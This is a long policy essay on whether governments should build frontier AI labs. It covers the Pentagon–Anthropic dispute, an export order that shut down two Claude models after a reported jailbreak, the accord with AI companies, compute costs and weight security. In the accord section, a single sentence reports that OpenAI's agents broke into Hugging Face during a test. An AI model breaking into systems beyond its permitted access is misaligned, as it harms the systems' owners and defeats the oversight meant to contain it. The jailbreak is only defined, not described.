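The Pentagon removed Anthropic as a supplier but did not get Claude on the terms it wanted. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, but the two limits in the court record are much narrower, and Claude had already been used in Maven, a battlefield system.

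Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq the day before. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier stock-market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic says its exclusion cost it billions in business, but investors evidently did not expect this to ruin the company. The damage might have been greater if Judge Lin had not suspended the wider ban in March. Anthropic had told her that it could lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. A small company that sold mostly to the government would probably have given in.

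The government also kept working with Anthropic on another model. It's hard to keep out a supplier that has something nobody else can offer, and in April 2026 Anthropic offered agencies access to Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to press reports cited in the U.S. District Court's order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, and NASA began using it that month.

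OpenAI said that its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those clauses are as strict as they sound, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had punished Anthropic for demanding. Amodei thought they were not that strict, and in a leaked internal memo he called the safeguards in OpenAI's original deal "safety theater". Outsiders would need the full contracts to judge who is right.

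A state with several capable suppliers can usually find one whose terms it accepts. That weakens the case for building a frontier model just to avoid one company's conditions. The case would be stronger if all the leading companies refused the same use, but then the state should also ask whether they had a good reason.

### The export order that shut down two Claude models

Export controls gave the US government a faster way to stop a company. They cover technology as well as goods. Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, so a company can break the law without sending anything abroad.

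On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. According to Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic could not reliably tell in real time which users were foreign, so the only safe way to obey was to switch the models off for everyone. Stan describes this as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

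The government was worried about a reported jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic complied, but called the order disproportionate and warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt the release of every frontier model. The warning is plausible, since people regularly find jailbreaks in leading models. But the danger of a jailbreak depends on what the model can do. A model that can find serious security flaws needs stronger safeguards than one that mostly writes emails, so the government may have had good reason to treat these two models differently.

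The government later lifted the order, and Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. The episode showed that a state can stop a commercial model within hours, without passing a new law or running a lab. This worked only because the models ran on servers Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, people abroad could have kept using their copies.

To decide when to use such a power, officials also need to know whether a jailbreak works, how much harm it could do and whether the company has fixed it. A government without its own testers must rely on the company or on whoever reported the problem. That is a reason to have a safety lab, but a government can make these judgments without training frontier models.

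Other countries may draw a different conclusion, because a hospital or ministry in an allied country could lose an American model overnight through a US decision it had no part in. Its government couldn't prevent this by regulating Anthropic or signing a contract with it, since neither would override a US export order. The government could keep a second supplier from another country, run an openly released model on its own computers, or build a model itself. The first two options are much cheaper, but the available models might be less capable.

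### Buying shares in AI companies

Governments can also buy shares in a company, but the US stake in Intel came with few rights. The government paid for it with $8.9 billion in grants and other awards it had already promised the company. According to Intel's August 2025 announcement, the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can profit if Intel recovers, but the shares give it little say over which factories Intel builds.

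OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake, which would probably work in a similar way. Kalash describes the idea as a way for citizens to share in the gains from AI. On a smaller scale, India may take a stake in Sarvam AI, which has had public support.

A government could put such shares in a public wealth fund, which holds investments for the whole population. The fund could pay for computing power, worker training or access to AI in schools. It could also pay residents directly, as Alaska does with returns from investments linked to its natural resources. OpenAI has proposed such a fund. Kalash points out that companies have a selfish reason to like the idea, because a small public stake may cost them less than strict regulation or a competition case, and it gives them political cover.

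The Pentagon dispute illustrates the conflict of interest. If the government had owned 5% of OpenAI in February 2026, banning Anthropic could have raised the value of its stake. Even if the decision had been honest, Anthropic's lawyers would have had another good argument against it, and the public would have had another reason to doubt it.

Kalash wants the shares held by a fund that is separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund would have limited votes or none, and any board members would be independent, with a purely financial task. Procurement would stay competitive, and the state would not promise to rescue a failing company. These sensible protections would also prevent the state from using its shares to influence what the company builds or how carefully it tests its models. A government that kept enough votes to have this influence would take on much of the responsibility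 of running its own lab.

Conditions on public support may work better than owning shares. AI companies want electricity, chips, research grants, public data and government contracts. Kalash suggests that a state could ask in return for safety testing, access for researchers, or an arrangement under which a third party keeps the safety documents in case the company fails. A state could write a testing requirement into a grant agreement without owning any of the company. But such conditions give it no leverage over a company that doesn't need the support.

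### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It followed several security incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The companies agreed to have internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic signed four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the company's label as a security risk.

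The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". Outside auditors could still be useful, because they might notice weak security or a skipped test before the public does, and a company would find it embarrassing to dismiss them. Their value depends on what they are allowed to see, who pays them and whether they can publish what they find. The accord is likely to work best for precautions companies already want to take, and worst for those that would delay a release while a rival goes ahead.

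Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI*).

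The Force has to plan for "SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. Its report is due after 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027. A plan from such senior officials could lead to new orders or a request for legislation. But the Force is not a laboratory, and it would need help from people who test models to check the companies' claims.

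The Justice Department has set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend priorities and advise on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation". When it asks, prosecutors should notify it about new investigations and before they seek charges. This could stop several offices from duplicating difficult technical work. It could also help political appointees protect a friendly company or pursue a critic, and Judge Lin's findings make that risk hard to dismiss.

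Federal testing before release is also voluntary. An executive order of 2 June put the NSA in charge of this testing, while OpenAI has suggested that CAISI could do it, according to Broadband Breakfast. Individual states can take companies to court, and California sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November.

### What the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require

Congress could make testing compulsory. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which probably includes the largest recent ones. Developers would have to take part and, if the department asked, provide code, training data and model weights. A company that released such a model without complying would face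 a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill would also tell the Department of Energy to propose ways for the government to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if this seemed likely to arise. Nationalisation is one of the options the department could propose, which has led some people to misunderstand the bill. The bill itself would not take over any company, and Congress would need to pass another law to carry out nationalisation.

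A law like this would give officials a right to information that neither contracts nor the accord provide, and it would apply equally to companies that never sell to the government. But if the department collected the weights of several leading models, it would become an attractive target for spies, even though it had trained none of them. The tests would also only be as good as the people running them, so the department would need most of what a safety lab needs.

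### What the new Congress may do

Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both houses. Early counts gave them at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and 252 of 435 House seats, according to Novak in *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*. Winning the two Senate races still open would bring them to 56, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so they would need Republican support. They would also need it to override a veto by Trump, which takes two-thirds of both houses.

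Investigations are easier, because a committee majority can demand documents and testimony. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will examine what technology companies have been doing with the administration. The White House may get advance notice. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* reports that an executive order requires government contractors to tell the White House about requests from Congress. Companies that depend on federal contracts might then be slower to cooperate, although they would still have to deal with a subpoena.

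Congress could also settle what the law should allow, which was much of the argument in the Anthropic dispute because the Pentagon had asked for all lawful uses. A law on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill, would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model. It would also apply if the government trained the model itself and there were no outside supplier to refuse a use.

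## What a government would need to build a frontier model

A government that wanted to train its own frontier model would need chips, electricity, data, researchers and time. Published figures for a model's cost usually cover only the final training run, which is a small part of the total. Most of the rest pays for experiments and the computers to run them.

### Chips and electricity

Governments and universities owned about 60% of the world's AI supercomputing power in 2019 but only about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80% (Pilz et al., *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). The real public share may be lower, because companies publish less about their machines. But states can rent companies' machines, so they aren't limited to the computing power they own.

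In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built and Anthropic uses. Its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

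Public machines are much smaller than the largest AI sites. JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer, opened in Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100, the chip analysts use as a unit of computing power. By Epoch AI's count, the largest single site already had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s that June.

A typical one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) site costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If construction costs are spread over the life of the equipment, the whole site costs $8.5 billion a year. Electricity makes up about $590 million of that, for about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours. Epoch AI assumes that the site uses 71% of its capacity, that cooling and other overheads add 14% to its power use, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The life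 of the chips affects the total much more than electricity does, because replacing them after three years would raise the annual cost to about $13 billion.

A state would therefore find it harder to get a gigawatt grid connection than to pay for the power. The US government has land that could help, and in 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for AI data centres.

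Chips are harder because companies have already ordered so many. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital investments in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024, according to Quartz (2026). *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) put spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026 and said even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand. The US government could use the Defense Production Act to have its chip orders filled first, which is much closer to the Act's ordinary use than forcing Anthropic to change its terms. Other governments would mostly buy American-designed chips and might need an American export licence.

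Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. But the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If this continued, a government that copied today's largest site and opened it in two years would have about one-eleventh of the record by then. Construction plans suggest slower growth. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, a little over twice New Carlisle's present power, although newer chips will do more computing per megawatt. In either case, to keep up, a legislature would have to pay for a site much larger than today's needs seem to justify.

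### Data

Companies train their models largely on text and code from the internet, and on books. This has led to lawsuits, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The US government would have an unusual advantage because copyright owners can sue it only for money, so a court could not order it to stop training.

Governments also hold scientific, medical and intelligence records that no company has, but these are not fully ready for use. Darío Gil, who leads the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, told FedScoop that putting a dataset online does not prepare it for AI, and that a huge amount of preparation remains.

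A new government lab would lack the records companies have of how millions of customers use a model and where it fails them. It could collect some of this data from civil servants, but they ask for a narrower range of things. Like companies, it could buy exercises for post-training from specialist suppliers.

### Researchers, pay and security clearances

Leading AI companies have few employees for their revenue. In May 2026, Epoch AI put annual revenue per employee at about $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI. If each had revenue of $30 billion, they would have about 2,100 and 4,600 employees, respectively. Many of those employees sell or support products, so a lab with no customers might manage with 1,000 to 3,000.

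The hard part is hiring the few hundred people who have already carried out very large training runs. The main US federal pay scale is capped just below $200,000, while the Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that stock awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Even a contractor-run lab would have no shares to offer. Some people would accept less for work they thought important, as researchers at UK AISI have, but a safety lab needs far fewer such people than a frontier lab would.

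Secrecy would shrink the pool of researchers further. A top-secret clearance often takes more than six months, and the US government rarely gives one to a foreign citizen. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that among the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more had earned their first degree in China than in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but a frontier lab that hired only cleared Americans would exclude much of the field.

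### A rough estimate of the first year's cost

The most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data. A government would need to spend much more than that to match OpenAI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs also took a minority of research compute spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

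Anthropic is a useful comparison because recent figures exist for it. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. Much of this goes to serving customers. In 2025 it spent $4.1 billion on training out of total costs of about $9.7 billion, according to figures from The Information that Epoch AI compiled. If 40% of its compute spending still goes to research and training, it now spends about $16 billion a year on them.

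In the low case, a government lab rents all its compute, serves no customers and can skip half of the experiments because others have shown what works. If final runs take 20% of research compute, skipping half the rest cuts the research compute bill by 40%. In the high case, the lab skips no experiments, builds its own one-gigawatt site and rents compute until the site opens. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, estimates that such a site could cost $47 billion with Nvidia's newest systems, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The staff numbers, pay and other costs below are guesses.

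| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Rented compute for research and training | $16 billion × 0.6 = $9.6 billion | $16 billion |
| Own data centre | None | $47 billion |
| Staff | 1,000 × $0.5 million = $0.5 billion | 3,000 × $1.5 million = $4.5 billion |
| Data, security and other costs | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Total | About $11 billion | About $69 billion |

The weakest assumption in the low case is that a government would save money by following others. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs because they have less to find out. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of training on more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, which an allied government could hardly do openly.

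Both totals assume that Anthropic's spending stays flat, but Epoch AI finds that the company's compute spending grows fourfold each year. If that continued for another year, average spending over the year would be about 2.2 times the starting rate, raising the low case to about $22 billion and the high case to about $88 billion. OpenAI would be harder to match, since it has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

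Even the first low figure is more than the annual budget of the US Department of Energy's Office of Science, which is about $8.4 billion for all its physics, computing and biology. It is also more than twice DARPA's budget of roughly $4–5 billion. Switzerland has planned about 7.3 billion francs (about $9 billion) a year for federal education, research and innovation. The high case would take more than half of all Swiss federal spending.

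The United States could afford either case, since even the high one is less than the Pentagon spends each year maintaining its weapons. The difficulty would be spending the money quickly and well. Most European states would need partners or a much more modest goal.

### Build, take over or pool

A government that builds a lab from scratch has full control over its design, but this takes longer than starting with an existing lab. With enough money, a new lab can still be built quickly. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023. By September 2024 its first large data centre had the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips, and in February 2025 it released Grok 3, which did well against the leading models of the time. But xAI could hire anyone it liked at any salary and buy from whichever supplier was fastest, which a government may not be able to do.

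Public buyers have to hold competitions for contracts, and losing bidders can sue. The Pentagon awarded Microsoft a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion in October 2019. Amazon challenged the award in court, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021, having barely used it. A delay that long would be disastrous for a frontier lab, because its chips would lose much of their value before they were used.

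Taking over an existing company looks faster because the model and the staff are already there. In the United States, the government would need Congress to pass a law allowing it. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not authorised the seizure. The Constitution also requires the government to pay the owners fairly. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares, and companies normally sell only a small stake in a listing, so buying all of Anthropic could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

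A government that bought Anthropic would take over leases for some of its computing capacity, because Amazon owns the New Carlisle data center and SpaceX also rents capacity to the company. The government would need to keep Anthropic's customers, whose payments cover much of the compute bill. Foreign customers would have good reason to leave a company that the US government had just seized.

The staff could leave too. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. Researchers who disliked a government takeover could make the same threat, and rivals would gladly hire them. Even a state that could forbid a company to sell its weights couldn't force people to do good research. A takeover would probably work best in a war or after a disaster, when more staff might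 think it right to stay.

Pooling resources with allies would make a frontier lab affordable for countries that could not fund one alone. The sums agreed or announced so far are small. The US Department of Energy and Japan agreed a $1 billion partnership to share information under the Genesis Mission, as Axios reported in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). In February 2025, the European Union announced a €20 billion plan for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. That is €4 billion a site if split equally among five, roughly a tenth of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre.

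Founding a lab jointly would mainly slow governments down. The EU needed nearly a year just to amend the regulation that its gigafactories depended on, even though its members already share a budget and a court. Partners would also have to agree on who hosts the lab, whose companies get the contracts, which intelligence services may use the model, and what role, if any, the project has in checking one country's power. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* proposes that democratic governments change the costs that determine where companies build data centres, which would be easier. This would give allies more capacity on their own soil, but companies would still own the models trained there.

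### Models that public bodies have trained

Several governments have paid for language models. A model's size is usually given in parameters, another word for weights. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word in the training text. Some newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. The compute figures below come from this rule.

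| Model and public backer | Date | Parameters | Operations | Distance from the best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B, from a state research institute in Abu Dhabi | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.8 × 10^24 | Behind GPT-4, which was six months older and probably used about five times the compute |
| Intern-S1, from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory | July 2025 | 241 billion, about 28 billion active | Under 10^24, on top of an Alibaba model's own training | Among the best open models in science, by its developers' tests |
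| Apertus, from Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre | September 2025 | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Near Meta's open model of July 2024 on general knowledge, and far behind the best closed models |
| K-EXAONE, from LG in South Korea's national programme | Around January 2026 | 236 billion, 23 billion active | 1.5 × 10^24 | Slightly ahead of a leading Chinese open model of mid-2025, by LG's tests |
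| Sarvam 105B, from an Indian company with subsidised chips | February 2026 | 105 billion, about 10 billion active | 0.7 × 10^24 | Near DeepSeek's model of January 2025 on some tests, by Sarvam's account |

Companies' largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025. Apertus used at most about a sixteenth of that, and Sarvam's model used less than 1%. Falcon, trained on about 4,000 chips rented from Amazon, came closest to the frontier of its day. The Abu Dhabi institute that built it has since published mostly smaller models. The gap has grown since 2023 because companies' compute budgets have risen while public ones have stayed about the same.

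These projects also had other aims. The Apertus team published its training data and methods, left out websites that had objected to AI training, and included text in more than 1,000 languages. It showed that public employees can train a competent model and explain exactly how they did it, which no leading company does. They mainly lacked compute, which a government with more money could buy. But nobody has shown that a public team can manage a run with a hundred times as many operations, where hardware failures and bad design choices cost much more.

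A model's parameter count can be a misleading measure of its capability. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute, announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Few outsiders tested it, and it had little lasting influence. China's strongest models now come from companies. The company Z.ai, whose investors include Chinese city government funds, spent about $216 million on research compute in a year, according to Denain and Wu.

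South Korea set the most ambitious target, 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In August 2025 it chose five teams to share public chips and data, and in January 2026 it cut them to three. It dropped the team led by the internet company Naver partly because its model had used a component from Alibaba. Starting from someone else's weights saves a lot of money, as the Shanghai laboratory found, but a state that wants independence has to give up some of that saving.

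### The Genesis Mission

The US government's largest civilian AI programme, the Genesis Mission, could easily be mistaken for a frontier lab. Donald Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. Officials compared it to the Manhattan Project. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, it aims to double, within a decade, the results of the $1 trillion that the United States spends on research and development each year.

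Genesis is building a shared platform that connects government supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI agents, so that researchers can test ideas and automate experiments. It also pays for research, and by October 2026 it had chosen 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals. One round gave $159 million to 12 of them, including a computer model of a fusion device and tools that should cut the time it takes to design specialised chips from months to minutes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*.

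Companies supply most of the AI. The Department of Energy signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*). Reflection AI, a start-up that favours open weights, is to provide models to the national laboratories (Axios, *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*, 2026). Two new supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, Solstice and Equinox, are joint projects with Nvidia and Oracle. *Genesis Mission*, a page from the laboratory's computing centre (ALCF), described them as still at an early stage. Nvidia has announced 100,000 Blackwell chips for Solstice, which could make it close in scale to the largest company sites of mid-2025, but many scientific projects would share it.

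Genesis will also have its own model, Genesis-Science-1. It should have about a trillion parameters. Its weights will be open, so a laboratory can keep one version for years and run it on sensitive data. The developers aim to teach it to repair old scientific code, manage long simulations and recover when a run fails. Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* adds that people will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources.

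The state will also rely on a company, the American start-up Arcee, to train Genesis-Science-1. Arcee has secured the compute, and government scientists will choose the problems, supply data and test the results, according to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026). Arcee planned to release the model by the end of 2026. Its previous largest model had 400 billion parameters, and the company put the cost of that model family at about $20 million. Genesis-Science-1 could be very useful to physicists even if its general ability is far below the frontier.

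In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil complained that people overlook the purpose of Genesis, which he described as "AI for something". The executive order also calls for computers that can support large-scale model training, so the department could attempt a bigger model later, but it would need its own training staff and much more money.

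About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion, largely in compute and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Gil denied reports that the department was taking this money from other research in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and both houses refused. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee, which drafts spending bills, proposed capping spending on Genesis work in three of the department's offices at about $468 million. That is roughly 4% of the low estimate of the cost of matching Anthropic for a year.

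## Arguments for a government frontier lab, and the replies

Matching a leading company for a year could cost a government more than $10 billion, so supporters of a government frontier lab need to show that it would do something companies can't. Some want the state to do all of a country's frontier development, because they think this would end the race between companies, keep spies from stealing model weights or beat China to AGI. Others mainly want the technology to be under democratic control and the public to share the profits. A public lab that competes with companies might be enough for those goals.

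### Would one project be safer than competing companies?

A company that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If the rival has the same fear, both will test less than either would like. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, each team can gain speed by taking fewer precautions, and adding teams can raise the chance that the winner causes a disaster, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. A centralised project would have no domestic rival, so it could in principle take the time to finish its tests.

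Some evidence suggests that the race affects companies' decisions. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) quotes a former OpenAI researcher who thought the company accepted weak security because falling behind would hurt it more than a government reprimand. He added that this was only his guess.

The best reply comes from Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A government could require every leading company to run the same tests, so that testing wouldn't put a careful company behind a careless one. Competition can also reward safety, because it gives companies a reason to look for flaws in each other's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

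Customers often can't tell whether a model is safe. They'll notice if it deletes their files, but not if it could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Competition therefore probably does more to make models reliable than to prevent catastrophes, so this reply depends mostly on regulation.

A centralised project could also rush without a domestic rival, because its teams might compete with each other or politicians might set deadlines. NASA had no American competitor in launching shuttles, but it had a schedule to keep. In January 1986 it launched the space shuttle Challenger the morning after a contractor's engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. The shuttle broke apart and all seven crew members died.

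Supporters of a centralised project can fairly point out that the United States lacks the necessary rules, and that federal testing before release is still voluntary. But the government that failed to write those rules would also have to run the project, which is a much harder job. Forethought similarly argues that a good centralised project and good regulation both depend on a competent government, so a country that can't manage one will probably struggle with the other.

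### Can only a state keep the weights from spies?

Careful testing achieves much less if someone steals the model and removes its safeguards. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees and exploiting unknown flaws in software. It sets out five levels of security, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the most determined operations of the most capable states. Reaching the highest level would take years of further work and help from national security agencies.

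Harris and Harris founded Gladstone AI, which has studied AI risks for the US State Department, and they think the danger is immediate. After interviewing more than 100 specialists, they concluded that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. Insiders had already told them that foreign states regularly stole the leading models' weights. They fear that China could copy a nearly finished superintelligence, sabotage the American lab's remaining work and finish the system first. They want the US to prepare a national project with a new gigawatt data centre designed for security from the start.

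Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, because the sources are anonymous and parts of the published text are blacked out. The public cases are less dramatic, such as that of a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. But a company may not know that someone has copied its weights, or may not disclose the theft, so the lack of public cases of stolen weights is weak evidence that the weights are safe.

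Even if the danger is as great as they think, the government would not have to own the labs to protect them. Private companies already build America's stealth aircraft under government security rules. Despite those rules, hackers copied design data on the F-35 fighter from contractors, but government offices have lost secrets too. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had taken records on 21.5 million people. Harris and Harris themselves note that American data centres rely on Chinese components and that the most advanced chips come mostly from Taiwan, and a state project would have the same problems.

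A centralised project would give spies fewer places to attack. Suppose each of four companies has a 20% chance of having its model weights stolen over some period, and the risks are independent. The chance that all four avoid theft is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 59%. A single project would make theft less likely overall if its own risk stayed below 59%, which is almost three times the risk at each company.

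That generous limit depends on the risks being independent, which they probably aren't. Companies use similar chips and software, employees move between them, and an intelligence agency that finds a flaw in one company's systems can try it on the others. The table shows how this changes the limit, using only invented numbers.

| Assumption about the four companies | Chance of at least one theft, which a single project must stay below |
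|---|---|
| 20% risk each, independent | 59% |
| 20% risk each, half of it from a flaw that all four share | 44% |
| 20% risk each, and spies rob either all four or none | 20% |
| Government help cuts the risk to 10% each, independent | 34% |

The calculation also assumes that every theft is equally bad. If spies want only the best model, a theft from the fourth-best company matters much less, and the limit is closer to the leading company's 20%. A centralised project with all four companies' researchers and chips would probably have a better model to steal than any one of them would.

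A single project would also be a more tempting target. Forethought expects it to provoke more serious attacks, possibly before its defences are ready. Some weak points also grow with an organisation's size, such as the number of employees a spy could bribe. Forethought guesses that centralising would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to break in and would have a stronger reason to try. This seems right, so security is a better argument for a centralised project if the main worry is criminals and small states.

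### The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that Congress would fund long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI equipment a DX rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for orders. This would let the government buy Nvidia's chips ahead of everyone else, but not seize a company. Despite its name, the program would not necessarily include a government lab.

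Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, criticised the recommendation in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The project was the commission's first recommendation, but as far as he could tell, AGI appeared nowhere else in its report of nearly 800 pages. He asked whether AGI would be more like electricity than an atomic bomb. Every modern military needs electricity, but a Manhattan Project to acquire it first would make little sense, because the benefit comes from using it in thousands of other machines. Ball also asked who would choose between the companies' technical approaches and whether foreign employees could stay.

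Ball doubted that AGI would need the enormous data centres that might justify a state programme. Companies have since built a site with a power capacity above one gigawatt. But they did so without a state programme, which is a different reason to doubt that one is needed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a fuller argument in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. He thought superintelligence might arrive before the end of the decade and give its first owner complete military dominance. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 the US government would be asking whether it needed its own AGI project. According to Faster, Please's *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, he expected the government to organise a consortium that the labs and leading cloud providers would join voluntarily.

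Aschenbrenner also argued that getting ahead would let the United States be more careful. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", he wrote, because the country could use some of that lead to work on alignment and then negotiate international safety rules from a strong position. This is the best argument for racing, since a country that is a year ahead, rather than a week, can stop for six months without losing its lead.

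His prediction has come partly true. American officials now openly discuss owning shares in AI companies and controlling when they release models, but they have not set up a consortium. In June 2026, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* said the US would consider a full takeover only in a crisis. It predicted that the government would first ask for information, then for control over some releases, and then for secure facilities and priority use of the companies' computers.

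### What happens to a six-month lead

A centralised project could increase the American lead by combining the companies' chips. But merging the companies would take time, and China could respond. The example below, which uses invented numbers, starts with American companies 30 months from AGI and Chinese companies 36 months away.

| Change, added to those above it | US time to AGI | China's time to AGI | US lead |
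|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 months | 36 months | 6 months |
| The US combines its chips and works 25% faster | 24 months | 36 months | 12 months |
| Mergers, clearances and procurement cost 5 months | 29 months | 36 months | 7 months |
| China also centralises and works 20% faster | 29 months | 30 months | 1 month |

In this example, the US loses part of its original lead if China speeds up by more than about 3%. If the merger caused no delay, China would have to speed up by more than 20% to have the same effect. The result therefore depends on how efficiently Washington could merge several large companies, and its record with military computer systems isn't encouraging.

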